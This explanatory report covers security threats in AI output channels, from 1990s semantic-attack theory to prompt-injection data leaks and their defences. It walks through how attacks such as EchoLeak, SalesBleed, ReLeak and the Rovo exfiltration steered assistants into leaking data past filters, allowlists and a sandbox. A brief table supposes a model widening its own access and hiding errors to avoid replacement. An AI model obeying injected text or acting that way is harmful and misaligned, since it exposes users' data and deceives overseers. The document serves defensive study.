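# Exploit-level and meaning-level threats in AI output channels

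## What an output channel is, and the two ways an output can do harm

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, then adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions. By itself, the model only produces text. An *agent* is a language model connected to tools. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as for a web search, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. The model's text can then have effects before anyone reads it.

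An *output channel* is any route by which text, code, files or actions leave an AI system and reach something that uses them. The *receiver* is whatever interprets the output, and it may be conventional software, another language model or a person.

An assistant in a company's accounts office might be able to summarise documents, send email and run code. When a supplier's invoice comes in, the assistant writes a summary for an internal web page, emails the supplier to confirm the due date, and writes code to add the amount to the month's spending. The code goes to conventional software, which runs it. The email may go to a person or to the supplier's own assistant, which is another language model. The summary has two receivers, first a web browser that turns the text into a page and then a clerk who reads it.

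The summary can harm both the browser and the clerk, in different ways. Browsers, databases, command shells and terminals are all *interpreters*, meaning software that treats some characters as instructions. In the source of a web page, angle brackets separate instructions from text. If the summary contains a script marked with these brackets, and nothing has neutralised them, the browser runs the script instead of showing it. The script can do whatever the page allows, such as sending the clerk's data to a stranger's server. This is an *exploit-level threat*, in which an output makes a receiving system do something its operator did not authorise.

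The clerk faces a *meaning-level threat*, which is harm caused by an output's content when a reader understands, believes or uses it. If the summary lists a £14,000 invoice as £41,000, the browser displays that figure without a problem and the company overpays. Accurate instructions for making a poison are also a meaning-level threat, because a reader can follow them.

An output can also harm one receiver but not another. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how groups of language-model agents withstand dishonest members, describes an agent that kept its verdict on a claim at "refute" while its written reasoning asserted that the evidence supported the claim. The reasoning would mislead a person or model that read it, but would not affect software that read only the verdict.

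The terms "exploit-level" and "meaning-level" are not standard. Security writers have drawn much the same line since the 1990s between "syntactic" and "semantic" attacks, but this report avoids those words because AI researchers now also use them in other ways. *Mood Matters* (2026) uses "syntactic vulnerability" for a model's failure to refuse a harmful request that has been rephrased so that it is no longer a command. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) uses "semantic" to contrast its approach with attacks that feed a model strings of gibberish. Both uses concern getting past a model's training to refuse, which is not what the older terms meant.

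### Syntactic, semantic and cognitive attacks

The older distinction comes from writing about war. *The Mesh and the Net*, a March 1994 paper by Martin Libicki for the US National Defense University, sorted attacks on the coming civilian network into three levels. A physical attack damages wires, switches and databases. A syntactic attack disables the network's operating logic and makes it crash. A semantic attack inserts false statements into the network, presented as real. Libicki wrote that casual observers would rank physical attack as the most dangerous and semantic attack as the least, but that the reverse might be true in practice.

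Libicki expected most syntactic attacks to be of minor consequence because a virus is a program, and computers of the time rarely accepted programs from strangers. They did accept data from many kinds of strangers, but "data is only acted upon". He predicted that this protection would weaken because future networks would pass code along with data and software agents would roam the network on their owners' behalf.

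The same agents would make semantic attacks easier. In one of Libicki's examples, a bank's lending program learns from the loan requests it receives. A flood of requests arrives from customers who all want the money paid into an unregistered bank, and the program relaxes its rules in response to the volume. Someone fabricated all the requests and, without breaking into any system, gained real assets for the unregistered bank, a front for illicit arms transfers.

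A year later, Libicki's *What Is Information Warfare?* drew the contrast more precisely. Syntactic attacks affect the movement of bits, and semantic attacks affect the meaning of what computers receive from elsewhere. A computer under hacker attack fails, while one under semantic attack keeps running and seems correct to its users but "will generate answers at variance with reality". Libicki's remedy for syntactic attacks was to parse every input as data and never execute it directly as code. Semantic attacks looked too remote to judge, because few systems vulnerable to them existed. The scheme included machines among the possible victims of false content from the start, and *Conquest in Cyberspace* (2007) kept it, describing the semantic layer as holding information that is meaningful to humans or to connected devices.

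The security specialist Bruce Schneier brought the terms to a wider public. His essay *The Third Wave of Network Attacks* (October 2000) recast Libicki's levels as a history, with physical attacks first, then decades of syntactic ones, and now semantic ones, which he expected to be more serious and harder to defend against. The essay credits Libicki for the scheme, and the version in Schneier's newsletter, *Semantic Attacks* (2000), links to the 1994 paper. Schneier's definition is different, however, because his semantic attacks target the way that "we, as humans, assign meaning to content".

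Schneier opened with a case that was a few weeks old. Mark Jakob, a former employee of the press-release distributor Internet Wire, emailed the company a forged release in the name of Emulex, a California technology firm. It announced that the chief executive had resigned, that the firm was lowering its reported earnings, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, had opened an investigation. Internet Wire posted the release on 25 August 2000 without checking its origin or contents, and financial news services repeated it. By Schneier's figures, the share price fell from $113 to $43, and $2.54 billion of market value disappeared, then returned within hours.

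The official figures are a little lower. The SEC (2001) measured a fall from $103.94 to $43.00 in the 16 minutes after news organisations republished the release, and put the lost value at $2.2 billion. The difference probably comes from the starting price, since *The Emulex Hoax*, an account on a website about hoaxes, gives $113.06 as the morning's high. Nasdaq halted trading, the truth came out, and the shares closed at $105.75. Investors still lost $110 million, according to the SEC's *United States of America v. Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001).

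Schneier noted that the people who lost the most had preprogrammed sell orders, which instruct a computer to sell once the price falls to a set level. False content can therefore "fool" machines as well as people. Schneier thought machines were easier to fool because a program accepts a narrow range of input and cannot request the corroboration that a person would instinctively look for.

The example is weaker than it looks, though, because the sell orders responded to a real fall in price, which other traders had caused by acting on the press release. Libicki's lending program is a clearer example of a misled machine because it takes in the false data directly. Both threats are at the meaning level, even though the last receiver was software, because the software did exactly what its owner had authorised.

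Libicki and Schneier disagreed about remedies. Libicki expected digital signatures, which tie a message to its sender, and human oversight to be ready by the time semantic attacks became practical. Schneier dismissed signatures as a "magic wand". The Emulex case partly supports Libicki, since a check on the sender would have stopped a forged email. But signatures don't protect against false statements from a genuine sender, such as an assistant's wrong invoice total.

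Thompson and Guillory (2025), in *The history of the semantic hacking project and the lessons it teaches*, recount how a team at Dartmouth College took up Libicki's idea between 2001 and 2003. On their reading of Libicki, semantic attacks manipulate decisions by a human, a software agent or an organisation. The team used the term "cognitive attack" to emphasise that human interpretation was at risk. Thompson's *Semantic Information Infrastructure Protection* gives autonomous agents receiving misinformation on a battlefield as a primary example of a semantic attack, and reserves "cognitive" for attacks on the human user of a system.

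In *Cognitive Hacking*, Cybenko, Giani and Thompson define cognitive hacking as an attack that can succeed only by changing users' perceptions and their resulting behaviour. *Cognitive Hacking and the Value of Information* contrasts this with an "autonomous" attack, which needs no action from any user. The 2002 magazine article that introduced the idea, *Cognitive hacking*, also opens with the Emulex case.

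Later writers narrowed "semantic attack" in another direction. Heartfield and Loukas (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and a Survey of Defence Mechanisms*, apply it to deceiving a user in order to breach a computer system's security, as a fake login page does. The Emulex hoax would hardly qualify, because its target was a share price. Readers of recent papers therefore have to check whether the victim is a person or a machine, and whether the term requires a security breach.

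### Two tests for telling the levels apart

The two tests below are this reference's own, and no standard prescribes them. Both involve working out what would happen if someone changed the output in a particular way before it reached its receiver.

- **The inert-text test.** Display the same characters as plain text, so that no interpreter can act on them. Does the harm survive?
- **The paraphrase test.** Replace the output with a faithful paraphrase in ordinary prose. Does the harm survive?

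Either change should remove an exploit-level threat but leave a meaning-level threat intact. The first test is close to Libicki's advice to treat input as data and never as code. The second relies on a conventional interpreter responding to exact characters, while a reader responds to what they convey.

The script in the web page is harmless as inert text. It appears as a line of odd punctuation in the middle of a summary and may puzzle the clerk, but it sends no data. A paraphrase ("a short program that copies the reader's data to another server") is equally harmless, because the browser has nothing to run. The paraphrase must be in ordinary prose, since a programmer could reword one script into another that works just as well. By both tests, the script is an exploit-level threat.

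The false invoice total does harm at the meaning level by both tests. The summary was already inert text, and the company still overpaid. It would have overpaid by the same amount if the summary had said "The supplier is owed forty-one thousand pounds" instead of "Total: £41,000". The harm would still be at the meaning level if a payment program, instead of a clerk, took the figure from a form. The program could not read a paraphrase in prose, but the wrong amount would do the same damage in any format the program accepts, and the program would be paying as its operator intended.

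An instruction that another language model reads has features of both kinds of threat. Suppose the assistant's email to the supplier asks whoever handles the message to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address, and the supplier's own assistant complies. (When the instruction comes from an attacker, this is *prompt injection*.) Under the inert-text test, neutralising the angle brackets makes no difference, because the instruction consists of ordinary words that a language model can still read. A polite rewording would probably work too. These results suggest a meaning-level threat, but the harm fits the definition of an exploit-level threat, because a system did something its operator had not authorised.

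*Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (2026) demonstrates such an attack using "skills", files of instructions that users download and add to a coding agent. The attack puts no code in the file. Its plain-language text leads the agent, which has ordinary access to the user's computer, to carry out harmful actions itself. The study assumes that the user has already installed the poisoned skill, so it offers little evidence of how often that happens. A survey of AI coding systems, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), describes the general problem as a mismatch between filters that examine the form of an input and models that act on its interpretation. The filter passes the input because the string of characters is harmless in itself.

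The paraphrase test is also less reliable when the receiver is a model. Some attacks on language models are strings of gibberish that an automated search has tuned to one model. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* describes these strings as overfitted, and they fail to work on other models. Gibberish has no content to paraphrase, so any rewording would break the attack, much as it would break a script.

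*Mood Matters* reports the opposite complication, in which what a person would call a faithful paraphrase has a different effect. Across 16 models trained to refuse harmful requests, changing the grammatical form of a request weakened refusals, although measurements inside the models indicated that they still detected the harm. Both works study requests that a user sends to a model. Neither tests text arriving from another model, though there is no obvious reason why its effects should differ.

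Language models remove the separation that Libicki relied on. A conventional program can parse a message first and then decide whether any part of it may take effect, but a language model is influenced by a sentence as soon as it reads it.

### The level of a threat and its cause

Both tests depend only on the output and its receiver, not on what caused the harmful output. An outside attacker may have planted something in a document that the assistant read. The model may have made a mistake, or it may have pursued goals of its own that its training produced and its developers did not intend. Each cause can produce a threat at either level, as these invented cases from the accounts office show.

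| Cause | Exploit level | Meaning level |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | Hidden text in an invoice leads the assistant to put a script into its summary | A forged invoice leads the assistant to report a criminal's bank details as the supplier's |
| Model error | A stray space in a command makes the shell delete the wrong folder | The assistant misreads £14,000 as £41,000 |
| Model's own aims | The assistant's code quietly widens the assistant's own access | The assistant leaves out of a report the errors that would lead to its replacement |

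This is why "threat" is a better word here than "attack". Heartfield and Loukas's definition includes a purpose, and the word "hacking" implies one, but a misread invoice costs the same as a deliberate deception even though nobody intended it.

Libicki came close to this separation. In a footnote in *Conquest in Cyberspace*, he added a fourth layer, pragmatics, for the intentions behind a message. He limited it to dealings between people until we can usefully attribute intentions or goals to machines, which he thought might happen.

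The cause of an output is hard to infer from the output itself. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, no instrument in the study could distinguish the work of hurried or lazy honest agents from that of a restrained adversary. The attacks contained more unsupported assertions on average, but the honest work varied so widely that its range included the attacks, and no threshold could separate them.

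Coding assistants, for example, sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. If a criminal later registers the invented name, anyone who follows the recommendation installs the criminal's code. The invented name is usually a model error, but *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) examines how an attacker can make it more likely by inserting neutral-sounding text into the instruction files that an assistant keeps between sessions. The recommendation looks the same to the user in both cases.

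The study's proposed defences divide in the same way. Checking that a package exists before installing it, or allowing only approved packages, acts on the output, so it doesn't matter why the assistant named the package. Auditing the instruction files helps only if somebody has tampered with them. Likewise, a clerk in the accounts office who compares the summary with the invoice will catch a wrong total whether it came from a misreading or from the model's own aims. The cause matters afterwards, when somebody has to decide what to repair.

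## Outputs that attack the software receiving them, and how that software is protected

A program that passes a model's output to an interpreter usually inserts it into a longer text that a programmer wrote. For example, the accounts assistant's summary goes into the source of a web page, and a supplier's name goes into a database command. The interpreter receives one stream of characters, and nothing in it marks where the programmer's text ends and the model's begins. The interpreter separates instructions from data only by characters such as angle brackets, so if the model's text contains those characters, the interpreter treats part of the data as an instruction.

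Security engineers call this *injection*, and it is decades older than language models. It can happen by accident. Suppose a database command puts a supplier's name between two apostrophes and the supplier is O'Brien Ltd. The database treats the apostrophe after the "O" as the end of the name, reads "Brien Ltd" as part of the command and reports an error. An attacker would put a valid instruction after the apostrophe instead.

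*LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* (2025), guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, starts from the premise that anyone who can influence a model's prompt can influence its output. Passing that output on unchecked therefore resembles giving that person indirect access to whatever receives it. Programmers already distrust what strangers type into web forms. Text from a company's own model can carry the same risk, even though it looks safer, because the model may have copied it from a stranger's document.

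### What each interpreter does

In a browser, an injected script can send requests as the logged-in user and copy what the page shows. Many chat applications add another interpreter in front of the browser, because models tend to format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation in which asterisks mark emphasis and brackets mark links. The application converts the Markdown into web code, which the browser then interprets. Email programs that display formatted messages are also vulnerable to injected scripts. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a marketing campaign sends model-written emails containing a script that attacks every recipient whose email program is vulnerable.

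A database command usually contains a few values, such as a name or a date, within a fixed structure. Injected text that is read as part of the command rather than as a value can change that structure, so a command meant to look up one supplier returns the whole customer table or deletes it.

A command shell runs the commands that a user or program gives it. Some characters, such as the semicolon, end one command and begin another. If the assistant supplies a file name for a command that converts invoices, and the name contains a semicolon followed by a second command, the shell runs both. Many programming languages also have a function, often named "eval", that runs any text as code, so an attacker needs no special character there. In both cases the attacker's commands run on the operator's computer with the program's rights, which is usually the worst outcome of the five.

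Dangerous file paths are easy to overlook because they do not look like commands. In a path, two dots mean "the folder above this one". If a program saves each of a model's summaries under a name the model suggests, a name that starts with "../../" leads out of the intended folder. The program may then overwrite its own settings or return a private file instead of a summary.

The terminal is the window in which programmers type commands and read results. It displays most characters but acts on some invisible ones. A sequence that begins with the escape character can change the text's colour, move the cursor, clear the screen or, in some terminals, put text on the user's clipboard. MITRE's *CWE-150*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, traces attacks that use such sequences to at least 1994 and links the renewed interest in them partly to output from language models.

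### Data that leaves when software fetches an address

An attacker may be able to steal data with an image address instead of a script. A web page includes an image by giving its address, and the browser requests that address as soon as it displays the page. The address can carry extra text after the file name, which the server receiving the request normally records. If a model writes an image address that points to an attacker's server and adds a confidential number to the end, the browser sends the number to that server. The user may see a broken image or nothing.

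An ordinary link works the same way, except that the user has to click it. Attacks that need no click or other mistake by the user are called "zero-click" attacks. According to Zenity's *Zero click attacks when TTPs resurface across platforms*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the image method against Microsoft's Bing chatbot in June 2023.

The browser is working as designed when it fetches the image. The leak is still an exploit-level threat by the inert-text test, because an address displayed as plain text sends no data.

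### EchoLeak

When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question about their work, the software around the model searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. By emailing the employee, anyone can add text to the material that Copilot searches.

In January 2025, researchers at a company then named Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak data. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public register of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the team's own account, describes the attack's four steps.

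1. The attacker sends a long email that repeats the same instructions under many headings, such as staff onboarding and leave of absence. A question about any of these subjects is then likely to retrieve it. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions misses the email because it never mentions an AI and reads like advice to the employee.
2. The employee asks Copilot about one of the subjects. Copilot retrieves the email and, following its instructions, puts the most sensitive item in its prompt into the address of an image.
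3. Copilot's software removes links and images that point outside the company. It recognises the usual Markdown form, in which the address directly follows the text of the link. It misses another form, in which the address stands on a separate line under a label, so the image survives.
4. The browser tries to load the image. A list attached to the page restricts images to approved sites, and the attacker's server is not among them. Microsoft Teams is, however, and one of its services fetches any address that a caller supplies. The browser contacts Teams, which passes the request and the data to the attacker.

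The researchers had first found a similar forwarding service in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, which the Teams service did not require. The attack could leak anything in the model's prompt, including earlier messages and retrieved documents. The attacker also wrote in the email that its recipient should never refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the sources it listed.

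Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the researchers published their findings in June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and Microsoft's statement that it had fully dealt with the flaw on its own side, so customers did not need to do anything. Microsoft told the researchers that the flaw had affected no customers. A later case study, *EchoLeak: The First Real-World Zero-Click Prompt Injection Exploit* (2025), also records no use of the flaw outside research.

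Ravia does not say which of the four steps Microsoft changed. If Microsoft repaired only the Teams service, the attack could be reused through another service that forwards requests. Ravia considers the second step the central fault, because there an outsider's email directs the model to the company's private data. He compares this to a program with few rights borrowing the rights of a more powerful one. Aim was developing a product to protect against that fault, so it had a reason to favour this diagnosis. But researchers have since kept finding new ways to get data out of the same assistant, which mostly supports the diagnosis.

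### A terminal that looked up an attacker's domain

Data can also leave through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet service that translates names into numeric addresses. When a computer looks up a name, the query normally reaches a server chosen by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore read any text placed before the domain in the name, even if no web page loads.

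In 2023 the security researcher David Leadbeater showed that control codes could make the terminal program on Apple's Mac computers perform such a lookup. According to MITRE, the lookup came from a control code that gives the terminal the user's current folder as a file address. The address can include a computer's name, and the terminal looked that name up.

*Terminal DiLLMa*, a December 2024 post on the blog Embrace The Red, applied terminal escape code attacks to language models. A week earlier, Leon Derczynski had described how models can write the escape character. The blogger built a small command-line tool that sends a file or web page to OpenAI's GPT-4o and prints the summary in the terminal. When the web page contained instructions for the model, the summary included codes that cleared the screen, moved the cursor and sounded a beep.

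For the DNS leak, the blogger used Google's Gemini, which can run code. A few lines of code produce the escape character more reliably than a model writing it directly. The Mac terminal flaw still worked more than a year after Leadbeater had described it, and it could leak anything in the model's prompt without the user clicking anything. In other tests, the tool wrote text to the user's clipboard. Most terminals, but not all, removed the final line break from pasted text, which stops a pasted command from running immediately.

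Embrace The Red mentions no fix by Apple and applies one in the program that prints the text. An option in the demonstration tool converts control characters into visible symbols, so the terminal does not act on them. The blogger wrote the vulnerable tool for the demonstration, so the case shows what happens when a program prints model output unchanged, but not that any particular product did so.

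### The Agentforce flaws

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep records of their customers and deals. Its Agentforce product adds agents that read those records and act on them. Salesforce's "Web-to-Lead" form, which companies can put on public websites, saves whatever a visitor types as a record. A stranger can therefore write text that an agent will later read.

The security company Noma exploited this in 2025 with an attack it named ForcedLeak. Agentforce allowed transfers only to approved domains, but one of these had expired, according to Dataconomy's *Salesforce Agentforce hit by Noma ForcedLeak exploit* (2025). Anyone could register that domain and become an approved destination. Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September Salesforce had stopped agents from sending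 output to untrusted addresses.

The problem persisted. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an April entry in a public register of AI incidents, describes how another company, Capsule Security, got both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio to leak data through public forms. Both vendors issued patches.

On 24 September 2026 the research group Zenity Labs published a further attack on Agentforce, called SalesBleed. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, summarises the disclosure. The attacker again submits a Web-to-Lead form. When an agent later processes the record, its text leads the agent to query company names and deal sizes and leak them through DNS. Salesforce's filter for outgoing links, Trusted URLs, did not catch the leak. The attacker needed no Salesforce account or stolen password, and the victim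 did not have to click anything.

Zenity reported the flaws in June, and Salesforce finished repairing the filter on 18 August. Poireault writes that the repair blocked the route by which data could leave. Zenity's researchers warn that the same risk exists wherever an agent reads outsiders' records, displays links or images, and has access to sensitive data.

SalesBleed could also have let an attacker make Agentforce post phishing messages to the workplace chat service Slack, according to *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026), a Japanese news report. Salesforce has fixed this too. Such a message works by persuading a colleague, so escaping or removing its special characters would not make it safe.

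### Encoding and parameterised queries

*Output encoding* rewrites special characters so that an interpreter displays or stores them instead of acting on them. For a web page, the encoder replaces each opening angle bracket with a short code that the browser shows as an angle bracket. The user sees exactly what the model wrote, but the browser does not run any of it as a script. Because the encoder replaces every such bracket instead of trying to recognise attacks, it also works against new attacks.

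This holds only if the encoder suits the place where the text will go, and a single web page has several kinds of place. In ordinary page text, angle brackets are the danger. Inside a script, quotation marks and line breaks are dangerous too. In a link, the address can be dangerous even without angle brackets, because browsers run some addresses as code. OWASP therefore recommends a separate encoding for each destination. MITRE also warns against decoding the same text twice, since text that looked harmless when a program checked it can become dangerous when decoded again.

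Programmers also overlook some of the programs that will interpret an output. A company may encode every summary correctly for the browser but also write it, unencoded, to a log file. If an administrator later opens the log in a terminal, the terminal acts on any control codes in it. MITRE's list of real flaws includes several in which programs failed to filter such codes from log files.

*Parameterised queries* protect databases by separating commands from values. The program first sends the command with placeholders for the values, and it supplies the values only after the database has parsed the command. The apostrophe in O'Brien can no longer end the string early, because the database treats the whole name as data.

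Programmers can often handle shell commands in a similar way, by bypassing the shell and starting the program directly with a list of values. A semicolon in a file name is then treated as an ordinary character. However, the program interprets the values too. Many programs read a value that begins with a hyphen as an option, and MITRE cautions that attackers can exploit this. For file paths, the safest design is to let the program choose the file name. Otherwise, it should work out the full path, including any steps up to parent folders, before checking that the result lies in the permitted folder.

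Parameterised queries stop data from changing a command's fixed structure, so they cannot help when the model writes the entire command. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks a database chatbot for a query that deletes every table, the model writes one, and the application runs it.

### Rules about addresses

A *content security policy* is a set of rules that a website sends to the browser with each page. It lists the sites from which the page may load scripts, images and other material, and it can forbid scripts written into the page itself. If the encoding fails, a strict policy still makes the browser refuse to run the injected script.

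For images, the policy's protection depends on which sites it allows. The policy Ravia found on the Copilot page had about 30 entries, several of which covered every site under a domain. The browser enforced the policy correctly during EchoLeak. It contacted an approved Microsoft address, but the policy could not control where that address sent the request next.

The same list included Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In June 2026, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) reported a leak from Copilot that exposed company files and login codes. On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, found by the team behind EchoLeak, which is now part of Cato Networks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes them in more detail. In one attack,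 the browser loaded an image and Bing fetched it from the attacker's server, passing on the data in the image's address.

An *allowlist* of addresses, whether the browser or the agent's own software enforces it, works only if every approved site still belongs to the organisation the operator had in mind and no approved site forwards requests for strangers. The first condition was not met in ForcedLeak. The second is hard to check, even for a large company's own domains, because such companies run so many services.

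The stricter defense is to fetch nothing automatically. A chat window can show an address as plain text and leave the image out. This prevents leaks through automatic fetching in that window, but other programs may open the same output later. Another of the ReLeak attacks had Copilot save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document with a link that contained confidential data. Microsoft's background software later processed the file, and the data left the company.

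Agents can also open web addresses themselves. Rovo is an agent that works across Atlassian's products for tracking tasks and storing documents. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes a user who uploads a guide found online and asks Rovo to organise some tasks. Hidden instructions in the guide make Rovo add the contents of tasks and documents to an attacker's web address and open it. The attack worked even when an organisation had switched off web search, because that setting removed the search tool but not the tool that opens search results. PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian in May 2026, and it was still unfixed when PromptArmor published more than two months later.

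PromptArmor faults Rovo for opening addresses that the agent had composed itself. Allowing only addresses that the user typed or that a search returned would stop this attack, but a patient attacker could still get a little data out. The attacker could publish a web page with 1,024 ready-made addresses and an instruction to open the one that matches part of a secret. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, each visit reveals 10 bits. A six-digit login code holds just under 20 bits, so two visits would be enough.

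### Control characters and schemas

In April 2026, MITRE added advice to its catalogue on language model output sent to terminals. MITRE recommends that the program sending the output let through only printable characters and chosen kinds of white space, such as line breaks. It rates this as highly effective because it removes every escape code. If the program needs coloured text, it can add its own colours afterwards.

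Developers could instead try to stop a model from writing escape codes by leaving the *tokens* for them, the short units in which models write, out of its vocabulary. MITRE rates this only "Limited" because a model might still assemble a code from several other tokens. The Gemini demonstration suggests that a model that can run code could also produce the escape character without having it in its vocabulary.

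A *schema* is a formal description of the output that a program will accept. The company's payment program might require a supplier number from its own list, an amount in pounds and pence, and a date. It would reject everything else, including a valid payment with an extra sentence attached. Some systems apply the schema while the model is writing and allow only tokens that keep the output valid.

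A schema's guarantees depend on how narrowly the designer can define each field. A field that must contain one of 200 supplier numbers cannot hold a script, but a free-text field can, so the program still has to encode the text before sending it to a browser. MITRE adds that checking characters is not enough, because the word "boat" contains only letters but is still wrong where a program expects a colour. A schema also cannot catch a well-formed mistake such as the misread £41,000, which is a valid amount.

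### Sandboxes and least privilege

The usual control for running code that a model has written is a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with its own files and little or no network access. The sandbox limits what any code can reach, without checking whether the code is harmful. A harmful program can therefore damage only the sandbox, as long as the isolation holds and nothing harmful comes out with the results.

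Copilot runs its Python code in a sandbox that Microsoft meant to cut off from the network. In the third ReLeak attack, the researchers bypassed this restriction and sent confidential data directly to an outside server. Faisal reports that Microsoft rated this flaw critical and fixed it on 17 September 2026. Even a perfect sandbox would not have stopped the attack that used generated files, because Copilot is supposed to give files to users. Generated files therefore need a separate check before they reach the user.

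*Least privilege* means giving a component only the access and powers its task needs. It reduces the damage from attacks but does not prevent them. If the database chatbot uses a read-only account, the command to delete every table fails, no matter who came up with it. A narrower query tool would also have leaked less in the SalesBleed attack. That attack requested company names and deal sizes, but according to the Zenity report that Poireault quotes, it could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach.

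Some tasks need wide access, though. Copilot is meant to search whatever the employee is allowed to see, and EchoLeak stayed within those permissions. Ravia proposes making the permissions depend on where an instruction came from, so that an outsider's email cannot direct the model to internal documents. However, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Devil is in the Context*, a study of how prompt injection attacks differ, that untrusted sources may contain information the task requires. An agent that lets such sources influence nothing may be unable to do its work.

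Willison (2025) uses the term "the lethal trifecta" for the combination of three conditions: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. An agent that lacks any one of them cannot leak private data to an outsider in this way, so a designer can also protect the data by removing one. But an email assistant has all three by design.

### Where a complete fix is possible

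The controls above differ in how much protection they can guarantee. Encoding can stop injection completely because languages such as those used for web pages and database commands have a formal grammar, a set of rules that determines which characters are instructions. An interpreter uses the grammar to turn text into a tree of nested parts. Let *T* be the programmer's text with a gap in it, *s* the model's text and *E* the encoder. The encoder is correct for that gap if, for every possible *s*, filling the gap with *E(s)* gives a tree with the same structure, in which *s* appears only as a single piece of text.

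Developers can check this condition from the grammar and the encoder alone, without assumptions about the model or the attacker, so a more capable model cannot weaken it. Parameterised queries meet it by design, because the database builds the parse tree before it receives *s*.

Markdown also has grammatical rules, yet Copilot's link filter failed because it looked for only one way of writing a link, while the software that displayed the answer accepted several. A sounder design would convert the Markdown first and then check every address in the finished page, where all links have the same form. This would close the gap in the filter, although approved sites could still forward data.

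No such fix exists when the model's task is to write code, because the receiving software is supposed to run the output. An encoder would make the program safe but useless by turning it into inert text, and there is no fixed syntax tree to preserve. Somebody has to decide whether the program does only what the operator authorised. Rice's theorem, a 1950s result in the theory of computation, shows that no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as never sending data to an outside server. Checkers can handle many programs, but they have to reject some safe ones or miss some dangerous ones.

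Even a perfect prediction of the program's behaviour would not show what the operator wanted. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but it is content to report if the user asked for a summary. Similarly, a script that empties a folder is correct or disastrous depending on the request.

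OWASP advises reviewing model-written code thoroughly and checking any package the model recommends, which is sensible but depends on the reviewer's skill. Sometimes the designer can avoid the problem by giving the model a narrower task. Instead of writing a database query, the model could fill in a form with a supplier and a range of dates, and ordinary software could build the query. The complete fix then applies again, but users can't ask questions that the form cannot express.

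### How common the flaws are

No survey seems to have established what share of deployed AI applications have these flaws. MITRE's entry on control codes, as updated in April 2026, lists their prevalence in AI products as "Undetermined". Coker (2026), in *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, reports an estimate by the security company Tenet that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable to a technique that deceives agents with fake reports. That estimate covers only one attack, which Tenet itself named, and doesn't measure how common unsafe output handling is.

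Chang and colleagues compared nine sets of test cases for prompt injection and found that most covered only a small part of the range of possible attacks. Even with all nine combined, 13% of the pairings of attack features they examined had no test. A product can therefore score well on one of these sets and still be vulnerable to attacks the set leaves out.

The remaining evidence consists of individual disclosures. By June 2025, Willison had seen the same kind of leak in "a dozen different products". PromptArmor links to its own reports on five products besides Rovo, including OpenAI's coding agent Codex and the email program Superhuman. These disclosures cannot show how common such leaks are, because researchers concentrate on well-known products and seldom publish a search that found nothing.

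The list does show that the flaws come back after a repair. Leaks in Agentforce were publicly reported in September 2025, April 2026 and September 2026. The Copilot cases after EchoLeak include the leak through Bing in June 2026, then CoSnitch, then the three ReLeak attacks in December. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes CoSnitch as combining malicious links with false entries in the assistant's long-term memory. Microsoft patched each ReLeak flaw within about four months of the first report, but Cato's researchers, quoted by Faisal, still concluded that "too little progress has been made".

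Neither EchoLeak nor ReLeak has any known victims, but a successful attack may leave little for the victim to notice. EchoLeak's email was written so that Copilot left it out of its list of sources. A Rovo user who reopened the chat after the attack would have seen the suggested changes to their tasks, but no sign that anything had left the company.

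## Outputs read by another language model

Output encoding protects a browser because a fixed grammar determines which characters count as instructions. A language model has no such grammar. Its operator can restrict what it reads and which tools it can use, but the meaning of the text it receives still influences what it does.

The surrounding program first combines everything the model should read into a single text, the *prompt*. For the accounts assistant, the prompt might contain the company's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the supplier's invoice. The model processes the prompt as a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ and calculates a probability for every possible next token, P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The program picks a likely token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The program generates tool calls in the same way.

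Developers put special markers between the parts of a prompt and train models to treat the parts differently. But the markers are tokens that shift the probabilities like any others, and they cannot stop the invoice's words from influencing a tool call. With a correct encoder, inserted text cannot change the structure of a database command. No comparable guarantee exists for a model, because the invoice has to influence the summary. The company wants the invoice to determine the amount in the summary but not the recipient of an email, and the same calculation produces both.

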